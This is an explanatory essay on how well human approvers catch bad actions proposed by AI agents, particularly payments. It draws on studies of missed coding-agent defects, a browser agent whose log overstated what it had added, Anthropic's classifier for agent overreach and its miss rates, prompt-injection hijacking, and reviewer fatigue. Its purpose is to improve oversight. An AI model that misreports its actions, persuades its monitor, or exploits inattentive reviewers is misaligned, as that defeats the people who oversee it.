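Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the visible checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that those checks missed. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

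Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time was presumably spent on the repair.

Knowledge of Python helped, with self-described beginners resolving 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure also helped briefly, as participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These counts are small, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

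*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, one participant asked for a pizza and ended up with garlic puffs and fries in the order as well. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, but the browser in the next panel showed that only two had been added.

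The researchers then built an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the wrong answer. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A controller could make the same mistake after reading a tidy account of how the agent matched the invoice to a contract.

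This is why the source of the information matters. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls before its classifier judges a command, partly so that the agent can't persuade the classifier. When its engineers left this material in, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases where the agent had overstepped. People have a similar weakness, called anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that people agree with a system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. The company could therefore make the controller look up the supplier's account number in its own files and type it in before the screen shows the agent's version.

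None of these experiments involved a payment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most empirical work on oversight for consisting of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, which is largely true of the tests described here. They are better evidence of the problem's direction than of any particular controller's error rate.

### Signing without reading

Long before software agents, organisations learned to produce genuine signatures without any review behind them.

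In many US states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home must file a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan. After the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage companies needed a huge number of these statements. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking the facts in them. At 170 working hours a month, that is about one a minute. The practice became known as robo-signing. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

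A passkey would have let the employee sign those statements faster, but better cryptography would not have helped otherwise, because he was who he said he was and he did sign them.

The health insurer Cigna is a closer parallel, because a computer proposed the decision. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a Cigna system flagged claims where the test didn't match an approved diagnosis, and company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said the system speeds up payment for routine tests.

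In both cases an outside rule required a qualified person, and the organisation had a financial reason to make that person work quickly. In a second ProPublica report, from 2024, a Cigna doctor said her managers had threatened to fire her for working too slowly. A company that wants a higher assurance level for its payments likewise has a financial reason to collect signatures, but no comparable reason to pay for the time signers spend reviewing each payment.

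### Why rare errors slip through

Even a conscientious reviewer with enough time has trouble spotting rare events. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in a simulated screening task. When the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation* also lists later studies that found this low-prevalence effect with mammograms, skin lesions, baggage images and road hazards.

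People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions that some misses may instead come from a habit of pressing "nothing here". Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and concluded that drifting attention was the main cause. If habit contributes, giving the controller a short time to cancel an approval might let them correct some mistakes.

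The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback worked, but they also produced more false alarms.

Looking for a T among Ls is a different task from judging an invoice, so the percentages won't transfer directly. But the mechanism is worrying, because as an agent improves, bad payments become rarer and the controller gets worse at catching those that remain. In the Python study, people missed 61% of the silent defects even though these appeared in a third of the tasks.

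### What an approval tells the bank

How much a signature should reassure the bank depends on three numbers:

- *b*, the share of proposed actions that are bad
- *d*, the catch rate, which is the share of bad actions that the approver refuses
- *f*, the false-refusal rate, which is the share of good actions that the approver refuses

The chance that a signed action is bad is then:

```
             b(1 - d)
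----------------------------------
   b(1 - d)  +  (1 - b)(1 - f)
```

Suppose 1% of 10,000 proposed payments are bad, and a controller wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones. The controller signs 9,702 of the 9,900 good payments. If they catch 90% of the bad payments, they also sign 10 of the 100 bad ones, so about 0.1% of the signed payments are bad. If they catch only 2%, they sign 98 bad ones, so 98 of the 9,800 signed payments are bad, which is 1%, the same share as before the review.

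The experiments supply some values in between. They come from very different tasks, so the table only illustrates what such catch rates would mean for payments:

| Catch rate | Where the figure comes from | Bad payments signed, of 100 | Share of signed payments that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | A hypothetical careful controller | 10 | 0.10% |
| 70% | Visual search with targets in 1% of searches | 30 | 0.31% |
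| 39% | Silent defects in the Python study | 61 | 0.62% |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 86 | 0.88% |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 95 | 0.97% |
| 2% | A controller who refuses at random | 98 | 1.00% |

The last row shows the general rule that approval multiplies the odds of an action being bad by (1 - *d*)/(1 - *f*). If *d* equals *f*, this ratio is 1, and the signature carries no information about the payment's quality. If *d* is lower than *f*, approval makes a payment slightly more suspicious. That could happen if the controller queries genuine invoices with untidy details and approves a fraudster's polished one.

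All six rows would produce the same cryptographic evidence and earn the same grade for human approval.

A company can improve *d* by sending the controller fewer requests, with a higher share of bad ones. Suppose software flags 90% of the bad payments and 5% of the good ones. The controller then sees 585 requests instead of 10,000, and about 15% of them are bad instead of 1%. That should help with both fatigue and the rarity of bad requests, but the 10 bad payments the software missed never reach a person. Anthropic found that its classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real overreaches, and advises against substituting the classifier for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

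### When a second signer helps

If two controllers each miss 10% of bad payments and their errors are independent, only 1% of bad payments will get past both. But together they will refuse about 4% of good payments, where one controller would refuse 2%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If two signers have the same miss rate *m*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share of bad payments that both miss is:

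```
m² + r × m(1 - m)
```

With *m* = 10% and *r* = 0.5, both signers miss 5.5%, which is much closer to one signer's 10% than to the hoped-for 1%. At *r* = 1, the second signer adds nothing. Misses will be correlated if both signers read the same agent's summary, as all three signers at Bybit relied on the same web page. They will also be correlated if each signer assumes the other is checking.

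Two independent signers are also not enough if both are inattentive. If each had the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, together they would catch about 25% of bad actions.

Anthropic's data allow a rough check of how reviewers' errors overlap, if the classifier is treated as a second reviewer. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught 137 (15%) of the commands it blocked but only 6 (5%) of those it missed, so they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. Adding human review to the classifier raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

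*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which double reading, where two people check the same case, reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. The company will probably gain more if the second signer makes a different check from the first. One director could compare the invoice with the delivery records while the other phones the supplier on a number from an old contract, and neither should see the other's decision before making their own.

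### Measuring the catch rate

The bank can't read *d* from a signature, but the company could estimate it. The most direct way is to plant bad actions and count how many the approvers refuse.

Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, a system airports use to test screeners by inserting a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain.

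For payments, the approval service could send the controller a fake request that copies a real supplier's invoice but changes the account number. If the controller signs it, the payment must not go through. Marking the request as a test inside the signed context would either reveal the test to the controller or require a screen that hides part of what the controller signs. It would be cleaner for the bank to record in its own files which of the random session values it issues under Schrock's quorum rules are for tests, and refuse any approval that uses one. This would also take the choice of test cases away from the company, which might prefer easy ones.

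#### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose the controller refuses all 60 planted payments. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 - *m*)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

```
m = 1 - 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049
```

If the controller catches all 60 planted cases, the miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. When there are no misses, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted cases, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 cases. If the controller sees 40 requests a day and one in 50 is planted, 60 cases take 75 working days.

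This bound applies to payments like the planted ones, and to a period when the controller was seeing planted payments. Planting changes behaviour, mostly for the better. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 32 students searched for two kinds of rare target. Adding searches with known targets and feedback raised the detection rate in the real searches from 68% to 76%.

#### Cheaper signals

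The refusal rate is easy to collect but is weak evidence of how well a controller reviews requests. Under the earlier assumptions, a controller who catches 90% of bad payments refuses 2.9% of all requests, and one who catches 2% refuses 2.0%. Anthropic's users refuse about 3% of permission prompts, which would be consistent with excellent or very poor review. If a controller has refused none of 5,000 requests, however, the company should ask why.

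A very short review time can show that the signer didn't consider the action, since nobody can read an invoice in 1.2 seconds. A long review time is weaker evidence that the signer did consider it, because the phone may have been in a pocket. In Schrock's example, 3 minutes 35 seconds pass between the request and the signature, and the record can't show what the controller did in that time.

More intrusive monitoring may add little. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate. Heart rate and cursor speed didn't distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and gaze wasn't a reliable guide. Participants spent about 62% of the time not typing when they caught the defect and 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading. Their confidence was nearly useless as a signal. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were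 somewhat better, averaging 4.1 out of 5 for caught defects and 3.5 for missed ones, but people would soon learn to inflate these ratings if their employer tracked them.

In a blind second review, an experienced colleague re-examines a sample of real payments without knowing what the first approver decided, and the company compares the two decisions. The difficulty is again that bad payments are rare. A random sample of 200 payments signed by the careful controller would contain on average 0.2 bad ones, so the company would learn very little from finding none. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 2 bad payments if the careful controller signed them and about 20 if the controller who refuses at random did, which is enough to tell the two apart. The company can save effort by sampling more heavily from large payments and new payees.

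#### Objections to testing approvers

Approvers may learn to recognise the planted payments, or warn each other about them. They can also protect their scores by refusing anything unusual. An approver who refuses 20% of the 9,900 good payments would hold up 1,980 of them, so a catch rate is meaningful only alongside a false-refusal rate.

Test cases may also differ from real frauds. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, all the planted targets were of one kind. Detection improved for that kind but not for the other. A controller who has practised on altered account numbers may be no better at noticing a real supplier that bills twice for the same work. The company would have to keep changing its test cases, and it can only plant frauds that somebody has thought of.

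A careful controller who sees changed bank details during a test will phone the supplier, who knows nothing about any change. The call wastes the supplier's time and may reveal the test. Unless the company arranges for somebody to answer such calls, the test burdens careful controllers the most.

A log of each employee's review times and mistakes is workplace surveillance, and the company might use it for purposes unrelated to payments. A fraudster could also use a list of catch rates to choose which approver to target and at what time of day. Reporting results by team reduces both risks but can hide one person who approves everything.

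These are reasons to test carefully and treat the results as estimates. But without a test, the bank has no basis for choosing between the first and last rows of the table.

### What a co-signature does even when review is poor

Some benefits of a co-signature don't depend much on the catch rate for well-hidden errors.

Requiring a person's signature prevents an agent hijacked by prompt injection from sending the wire alone. Even a weak reviewer is an obstacle to repeated attempts. If the agent sends ten fraudulent requests and the controller has an independent 13.6% chance of refusing each, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 - 0.864¹⁰, or about 77%. With a 5% chance of refusing each, it is still about 40%. One refusal may be enough to start an investigation. However, the agent's first attempt will probably succeed, and the thief may need only one transfer of $2.4 million.

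A co-signature also identifies a person who is responsible for the payment. The controller can't easily blame the software later, and an auditor knows whom to ask. Signers who know this may be more careful. Becker and colleagues mention a study in which video-recording people as they searched improved their overall detection but didn't reduce the extra misses for rare targets.

A signature requirement is a stronger deterrent to insiders. An employee who wants to route a payment to a friend's account must either sign personally or persuade a colleague to sign, and both leave evidence. The requirement deters people who already know that the payment is bad, so it doesn't rely on the approver noticing anything. Its strength depends on whether the company investigates losses and whether the keys belong to the people named.

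Asking for a signature delays an irreversible action. Becker and colleagues report that forcing people to wait before responding doesn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, so the delay may not improve the controller's judgement. But it gives other people and systems time to react, such as a fraud team that has just received a call from the supplier.

These are good reasons to require co-signatures for large wires. They support the claim that a named person could have stopped the payment, which is weaker than the claim that the person assessed it. But the company can also use the signature to blame a controller who had forty requests, no independent information and little chance of catching the fraud.

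### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks of overseers

In European law, the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds some of them into the system and may identify others for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place.

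The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate:

- to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies
- to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article names as automation bias
- to interpret the output correctly
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
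- to intervene, or to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar

Most of the five conditions for good judgement appear here in some form. The first and third points cover knowledge, and the fourth covers freedom to refuse. None of the points covers time, so a system could let its overseer reject any output while the overseer's employer allows 1.2 seconds to review each one.

Being aware of a bias is also not enough to resist it. Participants in the Python study had read a warning that passing checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they still handed in most of the silent defects. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer often controls that context, including how many approvals one person must give in a day.

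Article 14 doesn't require a signature or a measured catch rate. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters here for the same reason that two signers should be independent. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

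These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, enacted the Commission's proposed delay. Article 14, like the Act's logging duties, applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the Act's listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety rules. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Since the payment agent is probably not high-risk, the quality of the controller's review still depends on the company, its bank and their contract.
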